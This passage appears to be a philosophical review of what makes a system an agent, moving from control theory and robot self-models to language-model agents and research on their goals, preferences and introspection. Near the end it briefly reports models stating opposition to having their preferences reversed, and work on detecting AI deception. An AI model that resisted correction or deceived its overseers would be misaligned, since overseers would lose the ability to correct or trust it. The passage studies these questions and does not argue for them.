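For example, a room might lose 1, 2 or 3 units of heat an hour, each a third of the time, while its heater can supply 1, 2 or 3. The outcome is the heat supplied minus the heat lost. A regulator that always matches the loss gets 0 every time, so the entropy of the outcome is zero. If it instead supplies 2 units half the time when the loss is 3, the outcome is 0 five times in six and −1 once in six, which has an entropy of 0.65 bits. Supplying 3 whenever the loss is 3 brings the entropy back to zero.

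The proof generalises this. If a regulator sometimes responds to the same event with actions that lead to different outcomes, shifting probability from one action to another can lower the entropy of the outcomes. An optimal regulator therefore never does this. It may still choose at random between actions that have the same outcome, but it would do just as well if it always took one of them. So the simplest optimal regulator takes one action for each event, which makes its actions a function of the system's events. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system.

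Their title claims more than this. They acknowledge that some equally successful regulators are not models, though these are more complex than they need to be. A heater with two identical elements could switch on either at random and still keep the temperature steady. The function can also be trivial. In a cellar that loses 2 units whatever the weather, the best heater supplies 2 units all year, and its output is a function of the weather only because a constant counts as a function. Low entropy also isn't success in the ordinary sense, since a room always at 5 degrees has the same entropy as one always at 20.

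The proof assumes that the probabilities of the events stay fixed, or change slowly, and that the regulator's action can depend on the event itself. The regulator therefore doesn't need to remember, predict or infer anything, and a table that lists a heater setting for each level of heat loss would be enough. Conant and Ashby mainly had in mind regulators that respond to the cause of a disturbance before it has any effect. If ice-cold air blows past a cow, its brain temperature rises without falling first, because the skin detects the cold. A thermostat responds only after the room has cooled, which they considered a primitive method because it always leaves some variation.

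The theorem also concerns a model of the system the regulator controls, not of the regulator itself. Chai and Railton go beyond what Conant and Ashby proved with their principle that an effective regulator needs a model of its own capacity to affect the process.

### Beliefs that an observer attributes

Some machines regulate well with no apparent model. In a Braitenberg vehicle, light sensors drive the wheels directly, which is enough to steer it towards a lamp. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a theorem that covers such cases by changing what it means to have a model.

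A thermostat might have two internal states, ON and OFF. At each step the room warms by one degree if the thermostat is ON and cools by one degree if it is OFF. The thermostat then reads the temperature and switches ON at 19 degrees or below and OFF at 20 or above. If it starts ON with the room at 19 degrees, the room alternates between 19 and 20 forever. An observer can interpret ON as the belief that the room is at 19 degrees and OFF as the belief that it is at 20. These beliefs update correctly, since a room at 19 degrees with the heater on will next be at 20.

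Virgo and colleagues prove that this kind of interpretation is always possible for a good regulator. The observer decides which combined states of the agent and its environment are acceptable. The agent is a good regulator if there is a set of acceptable states that the two together never leave once they are in it. The observer can then treat each state of the agent as the belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it in that set. These beliefs update consistently with the agent's actions and sensor readings, and they always imply that its goal is satisfied. Conversely, any system that can be interpreted this way is a good regulator.

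The beliefs attributed to the thermostat depend on the observer's choices. If every temperature from 18 to 21 is acceptable, the same thermostat can also start ON at 18 or 20, or OFF at 19 or 21, and the room will stay within that range. An observer who includes all these cases will interpret ON as a belief that the room is at 18, 19 or 20 degrees. Virgo and colleagues accept that the beliefs and goals belong to the observer as much as to the system, although the patterns that make the interpretation possible are real.

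They also accept that the model may be trivial. A doorstop, for example, keeps a door open and has only one state, so on their account it has a single belief about the door, which it never updates. They see no need to take this belief seriously. A detective's beliefs, by contrast, change with each clue and affect where she looks next. Because even a doorstop has a model in their sense, they reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that anyone designing a regulator must start by building a model.

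The theorem covers systems that regulate themselves, such as an animal keeping its own temperature steady. But it implies that the animal has a model of its *environment*. A system could therefore regulate itself perfectly without a model of itself, even in this undemanding sense of "model".

Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, object that results of this kind assume a successful regulator and don't explain how it arises. They instead look for variables that a system forms for itself and that then constrain what its parts do. For example, *E. coli* suppresses its respiration genes when the temperature rises because a rise usually precedes a loss of oxygen. If warmth stops predicting a loss of oxygen, the bacteria can evolve a weaker response. This prediction is part of how the bacterium works, whether or not anyone attributes a belief to it.

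### Being a model, having one, and having one of oneself

A heater whose output matches the heat loss is a model of the loss in Conant and Ashby's sense. But to have a model, a system needs internal states that represent how things are and that change with the evidence. It has a self-model if some of these states represent the system itself. The house in the first section had a self-model once it recorded that its ageing heater's output had fallen.

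To check whether the house uses this record, an engineer can change the figure back to its old value and leave the heater alone. If the house uses the record to decide when to start warming the bedroom, it will start too late. The doorstop fails this check because nobody can change what it "believes" without changing the doorstop, the door or the interpretation.

### Preferences as predictions

Models have a much larger role in active inference, a theory developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston. The system acts to make some of its predictions true, and those predictions work as set points, as in Seth's example of shivering.

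*From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers* (Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy, 2020) describes these set points as expectations with a mean and a precision, both of which higher levels can adjust. If the expected body temperature is 37 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5, the deviation in a reading of 36 contributes (1/0.5)²/2 = 2 to the surprise. With a standard deviation of 1, it contributes only 0.5. Precision therefore works much like the weights that made one need count for more than another. Adjusting the mean lets the body prepare in advance, as when the brain allows blood pressure to rise during a game of dodgeball.

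In more complex systems, action depends on a model of future observations. A hungry person could buy a burger now or shop for ingredients and cook. The burger would end her hunger sooner, but if she also expects to be healthy and solvent, cooking may bring her closer to what she expects over the following months. Under the theory, an agent scores each plan by its expected free energy, which combines the gap between predicted and preferred outcomes with the uncertainty the agent would still have about their causes. An agent may therefore act simply to learn more.

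Corcoran and colleagues compare three imaginary bacteria. The first has a fixed expectation of being surrounded by food, and tumbles in a random new direction when the supply falls. The second also has an internal clock, which lets it schedule the activities that use the most energy for the warm part of the day. The third can work out what would happen if it tumbled on a dull day or on a sunny one, when the sun might dry up the food. Corcoran and colleagues call only the third cognitive, because only it can detach itself from the present and consider what isn't the case.

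Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, draw a similar line around what they call genuine agency. They need this line because their theory can describe evolution, and even the weather, as minimising free energy. On their view, a goal is an intended future state that may never come about. A system can have such a goal only if its model extends into the future and includes the results of actions it might not take, which rules out a thermostat that just responds to the present error.

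This kind of control requires some self-modelling, since the system has to represent what its own actions would do, but it doesn't have to represent itself as the one deciding. Corcoran and colleagues acknowledge that a system we can usefully describe as minimising free energy may not perform any such calculation. They report one proposal that gives the self-model a larger role, in which the top level of the brain's control hierarchy monitors how well the lower levels are regulating the body. If regulation keeps failing, the person loses confidence in her ability to control her own condition, which may contribute to depression. The proposal is speculative, but if it is right, a self-model could affect almost everything a person does.

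### Measuring how much an agent can control

In *Active Inference*, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) proposed a way to use this theory to compare the agency of AI systems. They measured empowerment, the most information that an agent's choice of action can carry about its next observation.

They calculated it for a simulated agent in a T-shaped maze. One arm contains cheese and the other an electric shock, and the cheese is equally likely to be in either arm. The agent can go left, go right or visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. Once it enters an arm, it can't leave, so it keeps observing the same thing whatever it does.

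| Agent's situation | Actions it can tell apart by their results | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2, since left and right both offer an even chance of cheese or shock | log₂ 2 = 1 bit |
| In an arm | 1 | log₂ 1 = 0 bits |
| After seeing the cue | 3 | log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits |

Wilson and colleagues call these intermediate, low and high agency. They conclude that only physical constraints can effectively control agents with zero empowerment, whereas controlling agents with high empowerment requires influencing their preferences.

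Wilson and colleagues' calculation is correct, but they set the agent's beliefs by hand and tested no deployed AI system. The same agent also moves from intermediate to high or low agency in a single step, so the measure seems to depend more on its situation and knowledge than on its design. By this standard, locking a person in a bare cell would make her less of an agent, though it would be more natural to say she had fewer options. The result also depends on how the modeller describes the observations. Wilson and colleagues note that in a standard software version of the maze, with 24 possible observations, empowerment is already at its maximum at the start. If they allow for the agent's preference for cheese, its empowerment is always zero, because it will do only one thing.

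They also distinguish the control an agent has from the control it believes it has. If someone cut the wires to the agent's motors after it had seen the cue, it would still calculate its empowerment as 1.585 bits, when it was actually zero. To notice the difference, it would need a model of its own body that it could correct.

### Robots that learn their own bodies

*Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (Bongard, Zykov and Lipson, 2006) describes a four-legged robot with such a model. The robot had eight motorised joints and sensors for their angles and its body's tilt, but no information about how its parts fitted together. It made a movement, recorded the result and generated 15 candidate models of its body that might explain it. It then looked for the movement where their predictions differed most. If two models predict tilts of 5 and 6 degrees for one movement and 2 and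 14 degrees for another, trying the second movement is a much better way to choose between them.

After 16 movements, the robot used its best model of itself to work out how to walk. When the researchers removed part of a leg, it revised the model and found a different gait. The self-model clearly contributed to control, because the robot tried out gaits in the model before using one in the world.

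Later robots learned more detailed models from cameras. In 2022 Boyuan Chen, Lipson and colleagues described a robot arm that learned to predict which points in space its body would occupy for any combination of joint angles. The model was accurate to about 1 per cent of the arm's workspace, and the arm used it to plan movements around obstacles and to detect and recover from damage. In 2025 Yuhang Hu, Jiong Lin and Lipson reported that a robot could learn a simulation of itself from brief, ordinary video of its movements and use it to recover from damage.

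But a robot can recover from an injury without working out what has happened to its body. In 2015 Antoine Cully, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and colleagues gave a six-legged robot a store of about 13,000 gaits, with a prediction of how well each would work. After an injury, the robot tried a promising gait, lowered its predictions for similar gaits if the result was poor, and moved on to another. It usually found one that worked in under two minutes. The researchers had built the store by simulating the undamaged robot, so a model of its body helped it recover, but it didn't need to model its injury.

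### The model of oneself as a knower

None of these robots represents itself as something that knows or decides, but the philosopher Thomas Metzinger thinks people sometimes represent themselves this way. In *The Problem of Mental Action*, he says any representation of agency has three parts: an entity exerting control, a goal, and a relation that connects them. In what he calls the epistemic agent model, the goal is usually to know something. For example, a person adding up a bill represents herself as working out the total. A commentary on his article *M-Autonomy* quotes him describing this self as one that "actively constructs, sustains, and controls knowledge relations to the world and itself".

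Metzinger distinguishes mental action from mental behaviour by whether the person could deliberately stop it. Someone adding up a bill can stop, but someone whose mind has wandered while reading can't, because she hasn't noticed that it has. In a passage quoted in Synthetic Zero's *The Myth of Cognitive Agency* (2017), he says that people lack this control over their thoughts for two thirds of their conscious lives.

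If that is right, people get through most of life without the self-model, so it can't be necessary for ordinary purposeful behaviour. Metzinger writes only that, when present, it accompanies mental action and possibly helps to produce it. He also regards the feeling of starting an action as a useful form of self-deception. A person can't observe the unconscious causes of a shift in her attention, so her brain explains the shift by representing a self that spontaneously caused it.

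Even so, recovery from mind wandering suggests that some self-modelling is useful. To return to the page deliberately, a reader whose mind has drifted to lunch has to notice that she is thinking about lunch and that she meant to be reading. This works like an error signal for attention. It doesn't show that she must also represent herself as the one making the correction.

### When felt and actual control come apart

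In 1998 Pierre Fourneret and Marc Jeannerod asked people to draw a straight line to a target while they could see the line on a screen but not their hand. A computer secretly tilted the line by up to 10 degrees. People steered their hands to one side to compensate and reached the target, but they reported that their hands had moved almost straight ahead. They controlled the line well even though their conscious model of the movement was wrong. They may not have needed an unconscious model of the hand either, since Powers's tracking experiments suggest that feedback from the line could have been enough.

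People can also feel that they control something when they don't. In an experiment by Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley, published in 1999, a participant and a confederate together moved a cursor over a picture of small objects. On some trials the confederate forced the cursor to stop on a particular object, such as a swan. Participants were more inclined to say they had intended the stop when they heard the word "swan" one or five seconds before it than when they heard the word thirty seconds before or just after.

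Wegner took such results to show that the experience of willing an action is an inference about its cause and not the cause itself. The experiment supports the claim about inference, but doesn't show that the experience has no effect on behavior. Vision is fallible too, as illusions show, but people still use it to cross the road. A participant who believes he stopped the cursor on the swan might try to do it again, so the experience could affect his next action even though it came too late to affect the first.

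A mistaken self-model can have immediate effects too. Some people who are paralysed on one side after a stroke sincerely deny it. The neurologist V. S. Ramachandran described patients who tried to lift a tray of glasses by gripping one side with the good hand, as if the paralysed hand were supporting the other side. This is the mistake one would expect if they were planning the movement with a model of their bodies in which both hands worked.

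### Telling a working part from a report

A self-model plays a part in control if changing it alone would change the system's behaviour in a way that fits the change. If someone restored the old body model in Bongard's robot, the robot would plan its walk for a leg it no longer had. A self-model is only a report if changing it would not affect the system's behaviour. For example, if the house displayed its heater's output on a panel but never used the figure, changing the figure would change only the display, unless an occupant saw it and called a repairer. In that case the figure would help control the temperature, but the controller would be the house and the occupant together.

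By this test, a self-model can take part in control without being the controller, just as a map can affect a driver's route without steering the car. The test also applies to a language model's reports about itself, since an accurate report might have no effect on anything else the model does. It is harder to apply to people because nobody can edit a person's self-model without changing the rest of her mind, so the evidence has to come from illusions, injuries and ordinary changes of mind. If the nurse who discovered what she had been trading for her evenings now turns down a shift because of it, her self-model has affected her choice. If she is appalled but accepts the next shift anyway, her self-model may still have influenced her without changing her decision, like the recovery assistant's attempt to weaken a craving that proved too strong. To find out, one would need to know whether the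 discovery raised the lowest pay she would have accepted.

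## How language-model agents fare under each account

Suppose a shopkeeper asks a language-model agent to keep 40 boxes of tea in stock without spending more than £200 a week. Each morning, a program combines her instruction, the stock count and the agent's saved notes into one text. A language model continues the text, and the program turns its output into an action, such as an email to the supplier. With 32 boxes on the shelf at £20 a box, the model orders 8. If only 6 arrive, the next count shows the shortfall and the model orders 2 more.

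The 40 in the prompt is a set point, because the gap between it and the count determines the size of the order. Training also gave the model dispositions, such as following instructions and refusing to send false invoices, but most of these aren't set points. A tendency to write politely, for example, doesn't involve measuring politeness and correcting any difference from a target level. Training itself had a target, since a program adjusted the model to reduce its errors or increase its reward, but that loop usually stops before anyone uses the model.

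Plans and notes hold lower-level goals. Replacing 18 missing boxes would cost £360, which is over budget, so the model might order 10 and leave a note to buy the other 8 next week. The prompt supplies the goals of restocking and staying within budget, training leads the model to treat the budget as a firm limit, and the note preserves the rest of the plan. The system as a whole therefore has a goal hierarchy, although no single part contains all of it.

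Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, compare a language model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to keep track of what he is doing. Without its notes, the shop's model would have no information next week about the 8 boxes it still had to buy. The paper also lists five additions that engineers use to turn a model into something like an agent: memory, planning, evaluation of its own output, tools, and interaction with other agents.

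### Which part is the agent

If a shopkeeper uses a language-model agent to keep tea in stock, the trained model itself has no goal about this shop's tea, because the same model may be running a thousand other shops and writing poems. A running instance, meaning one continuous use of the model, has the goal while the instruction is in its text, but the program that runs the model may start a new instance every morning. The whole system, including the model, the program and the stored instruction, keeps the goal from day to day, even if the shopkeeper switches to another company's model. If an agent is whatever regulates the stock, this system is the best candidate. But the refusal to send false invoices belongs to the model, so it carries over to other shops that use the same model.

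Philosophers have asked where the mind is in a language-model agent, if there is one. In a paper summarised on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers' work, Patrick Butlin and others consider three views the strongest. The first identifies the mind with a running instance of the model. The other two involve personas, the characters a model can take on, and connect them either with an instance or with the model. None of the three identifies the mind with the arrangement of program, notes and tools.

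In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) ask whom the law could punish. They argue that an AI's goals emerge from its training, prompts and accumulated memories together, so those goals don't reliably belong to any one model, instance or conversation. Instances in a cluster may share a goal or work against one another.

### A goal in the prompt and a habit from training

An agent that follows its prompt may be pursuing the goal or just producing familiar moves. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to tell these apart by studying both the behaviour and the internal representations of one agent. The agent, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, received a text map of a grid and moved one square at a time towards a marked goal. The researchers made 300 grids, from 7 to 15 squares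 wide and from open floors to mazes, and ran the agent ten times on each.

On the smallest grids, about 97 per cent of the agent's moves were the best available, compared with 79 per cent on the largest. It made no mistakes on open floors, but in mazes only two-thirds of its moves were the best available. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. A system with a fixed habit of heading for one corner would have done much worse after such changes, so these results are good evidence that the agent was tracking the goal.

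A second set of grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the useless key, the agent still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and the key lay on one of them, the agent picked it up in 67 per cent of runs. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the goal in the prompt competes with an association learned in training between keys and progress in games. If they are right, the agent resembles the infant who wants the toy but reaches for its old hiding place.

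The researchers trained small networks, called probes, to read the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. On grids 11 squares wide, the best probe was right about 76 per cent of the time. It recovered a blurred map that placed the agent and the goal, on average, less than two squares from their true positions. Another probe predicted the agent's next move from its activity after reasoning with 66 per cent accuracy, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. From activity before reasoning, it predicted the first five moves 7 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing.

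The blurred map may explain some of the agent's mistakes. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded one, so the agent may have been pursuing the goal with an inaccurate map. But across grid sizes, about 87 per cent of its moves fitted the real grid and only 83 per cent fitted the decoded one, so the agent can't have been using exactly the decoded map to choose its moves. Allowing several possible positions for the agent and the goal improved the fit, but also gave each move more chances to count as correct.

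Arghal and colleagues also altered the agent's internal activity to see whether it would move differently. Changing the activity at a single layer, where a probe could read the map, had no effect. Changing all the layers at once had an effect, but only at certain places in the text. For followers of Dennett, the behaviour is enough to justify attributing a goal. Realists want an internal state that represents the goal and guides action, and so far they have a state that correlates with the goal but no proof that it guides action.

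### Whether stated preferences form one scale

The tea target disappears if someone deletes it from the prompt, but training might also leave a model with lasting preferences about the world. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such preferences in 23 language models. They used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly asked each model which of two it preferred. They presented each pair in both orders because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first.

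They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with a mean μ and a variance σ² to allow for inconsistent answers. The model's probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1.0 and 0.4 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 73 per cent of the time. If one set of utilities predicts nearly all the choices, the model behaves as if it had a single scale of value.

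Larger models came much closer to having consistent preferences. If a model answered at random, a quarter of triples of outcomes would form a circle, as the hungry animal's three places did under majority rule. In the largest models, less than 1 per cent did. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Probes could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activity.

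Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, used a stricter test. Suppose a model ranks a painting above a violin and a violin above a book 60 per cent of the time, and otherwise ranks the violin first, the book second and the painting last. It will choose the painting over the violin 60 per cent of the time, the violin over the book every time, and the painting over the book 60 per cent of the time. These preferences are not circular, but they don't fit a single scale with random noise. On such a scale the painting would rank above the violin, so the model should choose it over the book at least as often as it chooses the violin over the book, which here is every time.

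Chawla and colleagues had seven open models compare every pair of items in sets of 50, varying the wording and the order. In two tasks, the models judged which joke was funnier or whom a runaway car should sacrifice. In the other two, they made factual comparisons of city populations or isotope half-lives. One model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete. Violations of the single-scale rule were significant for every model and task, even with the wording and order held fixed.

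One proposal is that a model is a "parliament of thoughts", with several consistent rankings that each produce some of its answers. On the car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.0 to 4.9 across the models and was 2.6 for human answers. This would be bad for unity of purpose, because the agent could act consistently within each day and still undo on Tuesday what it did on Monday.

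It is less clear that the rankings represent competing values. Describing one model's judgements about city populations took nearly five rankings, though the model presumably had no conflict of values on that subject. Different ways of guessing may produce the same pattern. Some models also broke the single-scale rule on tasks where the method found only one ranking, so the parliament doesn't explain every violation. Chawla and colleagues say only that models behave *as if* they had several rankings. Their results are compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues, since preferences can be free of circles and still not fit a single scale.

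### Preferences that don't motivate

Even a perfectly consistent ranking might not be a set of goals. A drive makes a system try harder, so Zhou and Ackerman (*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, 2026) tested whether models do better work when it serves an outcome they prefer. They first repeated the forced choices with seven models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting. Then they asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. If the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome such as saving lives in a certain country. The outcome was near the top of that model's ranking in one version and near the bottom in the other.

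Three judges, also language models, compared the two entries without seeing what either would fund.

| Contrast between two prompts | Share of decided comparisons won by the first |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea to work hard or no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

The preferred outcomes made no reliable difference in any of the four tasks. The other rows rule out easy explanations for this, since the models could do better work when the prompt called for it, the judges could tell when they did, and an outcome could affect quality if it was harmful enough.

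The experiment doesn't show that the models have no preferences, since a professional translator might also prefer one charity to another and work equally hard for both. Zhou and Ackerman also cite other work in which models' preferences did predict their advice on donations. But the experiment does show that a high place in the ranking doesn't act like a strong drive on this kind of work. In Bach's architecture, needs give goals their motivating force, but an instruction in the prompt influenced these models far more than anything they said they valued.

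### What models can report about themselves

The shop agent could easily have a self-model in its notes. If the agent has a note that it can't open attachments, it will ask the supplier to paste the price list into an email. Deleting the note would change that, so by the test in the previous section this self-model helps control what the agent does. Telling a model that it is a world-class essayist also changes what it does, although the model may treat the description as a request for better essays rather than a fact about itself.

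It is harder to tell whether the language model has a self-model of its own, because its training data includes a great deal of text about language models, so it can describe one without examining itself. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues avoided this problem in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). They trained models to behave in a particular way, such as choosing risky gambles, on data that never described the behaviour. The models could then describe it, for example by saying they were inclined to take risks. Researchers call this behavioural self-awareness, and *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) investigates the simplest conditions in which it arises.

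An earlier study, *Looking Inward* (2024), trained models to predict what they would do in hypothetical situations. A model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the same data could predict it, so the first model seems to have had some information about itself that was not in the data. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed to match.

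*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more direct test. The researchers identified patterns of internal activity that correspond to particular concepts and added one to the model's activity during a conversation. They told the model that this might happen and asked whether it noticed anything. Models could sometimes detect and name the added concept. Claude Opus 4.1 identified "all caps" immediately, before it had written anything from which it could have guessed the concept. It also called the thought overly intense, which the researchers warn may be an embellishment.

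Control trials, in which no concept is added, are essential because the question itself encourages the model to answer yes. In the follow-up *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), half the trials are controls, and the model is told so. In 100 such trials, a model that always says yes would be right about all 50 additions and wrong about all 50 controls, so its correct answers would not be evidence of detection. A model that says yes to 10 additions and no controls misses most of the additions but must be detecting something. The follow-up also judges separately whether the model names the right concept, because a model may detect that a concept was added but name the sea when the concept was bread.

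Butlin's paper *Higher-order representation in AI* (2026) defines a higher-order representation as one that is about another representation. People form them through introspection and metacognition, and philosophers have linked them with many capacities, including consciousness. By this definition, a model with a state about capitals has a higher-order representation of it only if a further state represents the first as being about capitals. A state that merely activates the concept "all caps" does not qualify, even if it leads to the right answer. An accurate report is some evidence of the further state, but a simpler mechanism might produce the same report by detecting unusual activity and naming whichever concept is most active.

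These experiments show that reports can depend on internal facts, but the sufficiency claim requires that a model use what it represents about itself to decide what to do. To test this, researchers would have to change, for example, a model's representation of its appetite for risk without changing the appetite itself, then see whether it started choosing more cautiously. Self-reports can also be wrong about important choices. Mazeika and colleagues inferred from GPT-4o's answers that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They say the same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's when asked directly.

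### Nothing at stake

Barandiaran and Almendros apply the three conditions for agency that Barandiaran and colleagues set out in 2009, and conclude that language models clearly fail two of them and meet the third only in part. They grant that language models can easily count as agents on theories that define the mind by its processing of representations. On their own account, better evidence about goals and introspection wouldn't settle whether language models are agents.

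A language-model agent doesn't meet the individuality condition because it doesn't produce or maintain itself. People supply the power and replace the chips, and the chips work the same way whatever the model is doing. It doesn't meet the normativity condition because its standards come from an error function that its trainers chose, and nothing happens to it if it falls short of them. If an agent managing a shop's stock lets the tea run out, the shopkeeper loses customers but the model is unchanged.

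Language-model agents do somewhat better on interactional asymmetry, the condition that an agent be the source of what it does. A model on its own only responds to prompts, but each word it writes becomes part of its next input, and an agent's notes and plans extend this feedback over days. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a plain model to something rolling down a slope, and allow that a well-designed agent can partly reshape the slope. They still call a language model an automaton rather than an agent. Its output has the structure of purposeful writing because people with purposes wrote the texts it learned from.

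They argue that a model never realises its mistake unless someone prompts it to look, but they also describe how developers now train models to check their own reasoning, which weakens the argument. A model that writes "wait, that's wrong" halfway through a calculation has noticed an error without a prompt. Their argument about stakes is stronger, because checking its reasoning does not make an empty shelf bad for the model.

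A larger system built around AI agents could have something at stake. Arbel and colleagues propose a legal entity, the "A-corp", that humans own and AIs run. It would hold its own money and pay for its own computing, and if it wasted its resources, it would run out of them and cease to exist. They designed it to make AIs answerable to the law, but it would also resemble the delivery robot that had to earn its electricity. The A-corp would have more to lose than the shop agent, though it would still depend on people to make its chips.

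If purposes need feeling, it also matters what the agent has to lose, and the experiments give little evidence that it has anything to lose. A note that the last three orders arrived late can make the agent avoid a supplier, so an evaluation can affect what it does next without further training. Butlin's conditions for good or bad experience require something of this kind, but they also require consciousness, which the note doesn't show. Zhou and Ackerman's result is another reason for caution, because if an outcome that a model claims to prefer doesn't motivate it, the claim is poor evidence that anything would please it.

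### Whether a language-model agent has desires

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* that some language-model agents have beliefs and desires. The shop agent shows the appeal of this view. If someone changes the recorded count from 32 to 20, the agent orders more, as it would with a false belief. If someone changes the target from 40 to 50, it also orders more, as it would with a stronger desire for tea. The two records affect its behaviour separately and combine to produce an order, which is much of what beliefs and desires do.

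In *The agency in language agents*, Butlin replies that such systems may not be agents, because they select their actions by querying a language model. A man who wants nothing himself could read a list of somebody's beliefs and desires, predict what that person would do, and do it. His actions would fit the list, but the list would not describe what he wants. A language model might likewise use the shopkeeper's text to predict what a competent stock manager would write, and then write it.

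The same problem arises in detecting deception. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind say it is unclear whether a model playing a deceptive character intends to deceive. They add that there may be no fact about what current models believe or want.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could answer that the query happens inside the system. A person also relies on parts of the brain that have no desires of their own, and nobody concludes from this that the person has none. This reply seems right if the agent is the whole system, but much less persuasive if the agent is supposed to be the language model.

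On Butlin's earlier account, whether a language-model agent meets his condition depends largely on its training. A model that has only learned to continue human texts resembles the mimic that copied the trained mouse's choices. Developers then use reinforcement learning, but a rating for a single reply is like a payout from a slot machine, since the reply doesn't change what the model faces next. A model rewarded at the end of long tasks with tools would meet the condition, because each action affects its later situation. However, it would have learned to finish tasks in general, and the tea would matter only because the current task involves it.

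van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, also base agency on history, but they mean the history of an individual. A cat that has learned to enjoy pushing mugs off tables acts from what has happened to that cat. They held that an agent's own past must shape both its actions and its goals, and that the language models of the time didn't meet this requirement. They suggested combining a program that stores and reflects on an agent's memories with modules that let it carry out experiments. The shop agent has some of this, because its notes about late deliveries change how it orders. They don't change what it is trying to achieve. If a year of notes led it to aim for 60 boxes in winter without asking, its history would have begun to shape its goals as well.

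### Owning what it does

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, denies that language models can be responsible for anything they write. A model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and a random draw picks one. If a model managing a shop's tea supply gives "order" a probability of 0.7 and "wait" 0.3, it will order tea on about seven mornings out of ten. Keshet argues that this variation isn't a choice, because the model hasn't endorsed or committed itself to either word. He holds that responsibility requires commitments that mean something to the system itself, whereas a model's words have meaning only because people interpret them.

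Keshet is right that randomness doesn't amount to choosing. But the random draw is only the last step, and it doesn't show what happened in the calculation that made "order" more likely. He also says that producing an output involves no self-reference, which is hard to reconcile with models that can sometimes detect a change in their own activity. His case rests on the claim that a model's states have no meaning of their own, so it depends on the same dispute about representation that divides realists from Dennett.

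Frankfurt would ask whether the agent has a desire about which of its desires should move it. The closest evidence comes from Mazeika and colleagues, who asked models to evaluate futures in which one of their preferences had reversed. Larger models were more opposed to these reversals, especially of strong preferences. That is a preference about preferences, but the models only stated it in forced choices, and Mazeika and colleagues don't claim that present models act to protect their values. A second-order volition would have to show up in behaviour, as when the recovery assistant weakened its own craving.

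### Verdicts on the shop's agent

| Account | Verdict | Reason | Change in design that would alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback control | Has a purpose | The gap between the count and the target drives the order | Ordering a fixed amount without counting |
| Needs, purposes and a self-model (Bach) | Falls short of a full agent | It plans ahead and sets lower goals, but they serve the shopkeeper's needs | Lasting needs of its own, and a self-model that tracks them |
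| Best explanation (Dennett, List) | An agent, though a slight one if all it does is reorder tea | Its goal predicts how it will handle late deliveries and tight budgets | Limiting it to a task that a one-line rule predicts as well |
| Self-maintenance | Not an agent | Barandiaran and Almendros find that it neither maintains itself nor has anything at stake | Making its existence depend on its success, and having it maintain its own parts |
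| Feeling | No known purposes of its own | Nobody has shown that it feels anything | Whatever produces feeling, which for Seth may require something much more like a living body |
| Endorsement (Frankfurt) | Not a reflective agent | Nothing in it controls which of its motives prevails | A self-model of its motives, and a goal about which should prevail |
| Ownership of commitments | Not responsible for what it does | Keshet holds that its words mean nothing to it | States with meaning for the system itself, which he thinks this kind of model can't have |
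| Goals from designers (Popa) | Has only derived goals | The developer and the shopkeeper supplied them | Ultimate goals that no person set |
| Learning from consequences (Butlin) | Depends on how the model was trained | Copying human texts doesn't count, but learning from the results of its actions does | Reinforcement learning on long tasks |
| Individual history | Not yet an agent | Its past affects its methods but not its goals, as van Lier and Muñoz-Gil require | Memories that can revise its goals |
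| Unity of purpose (Shea) | Limited unity | Chawla and colleagues found that models' choices don't fit a single scale | A mechanism that keeps its trade-offs stable from one run to the next |
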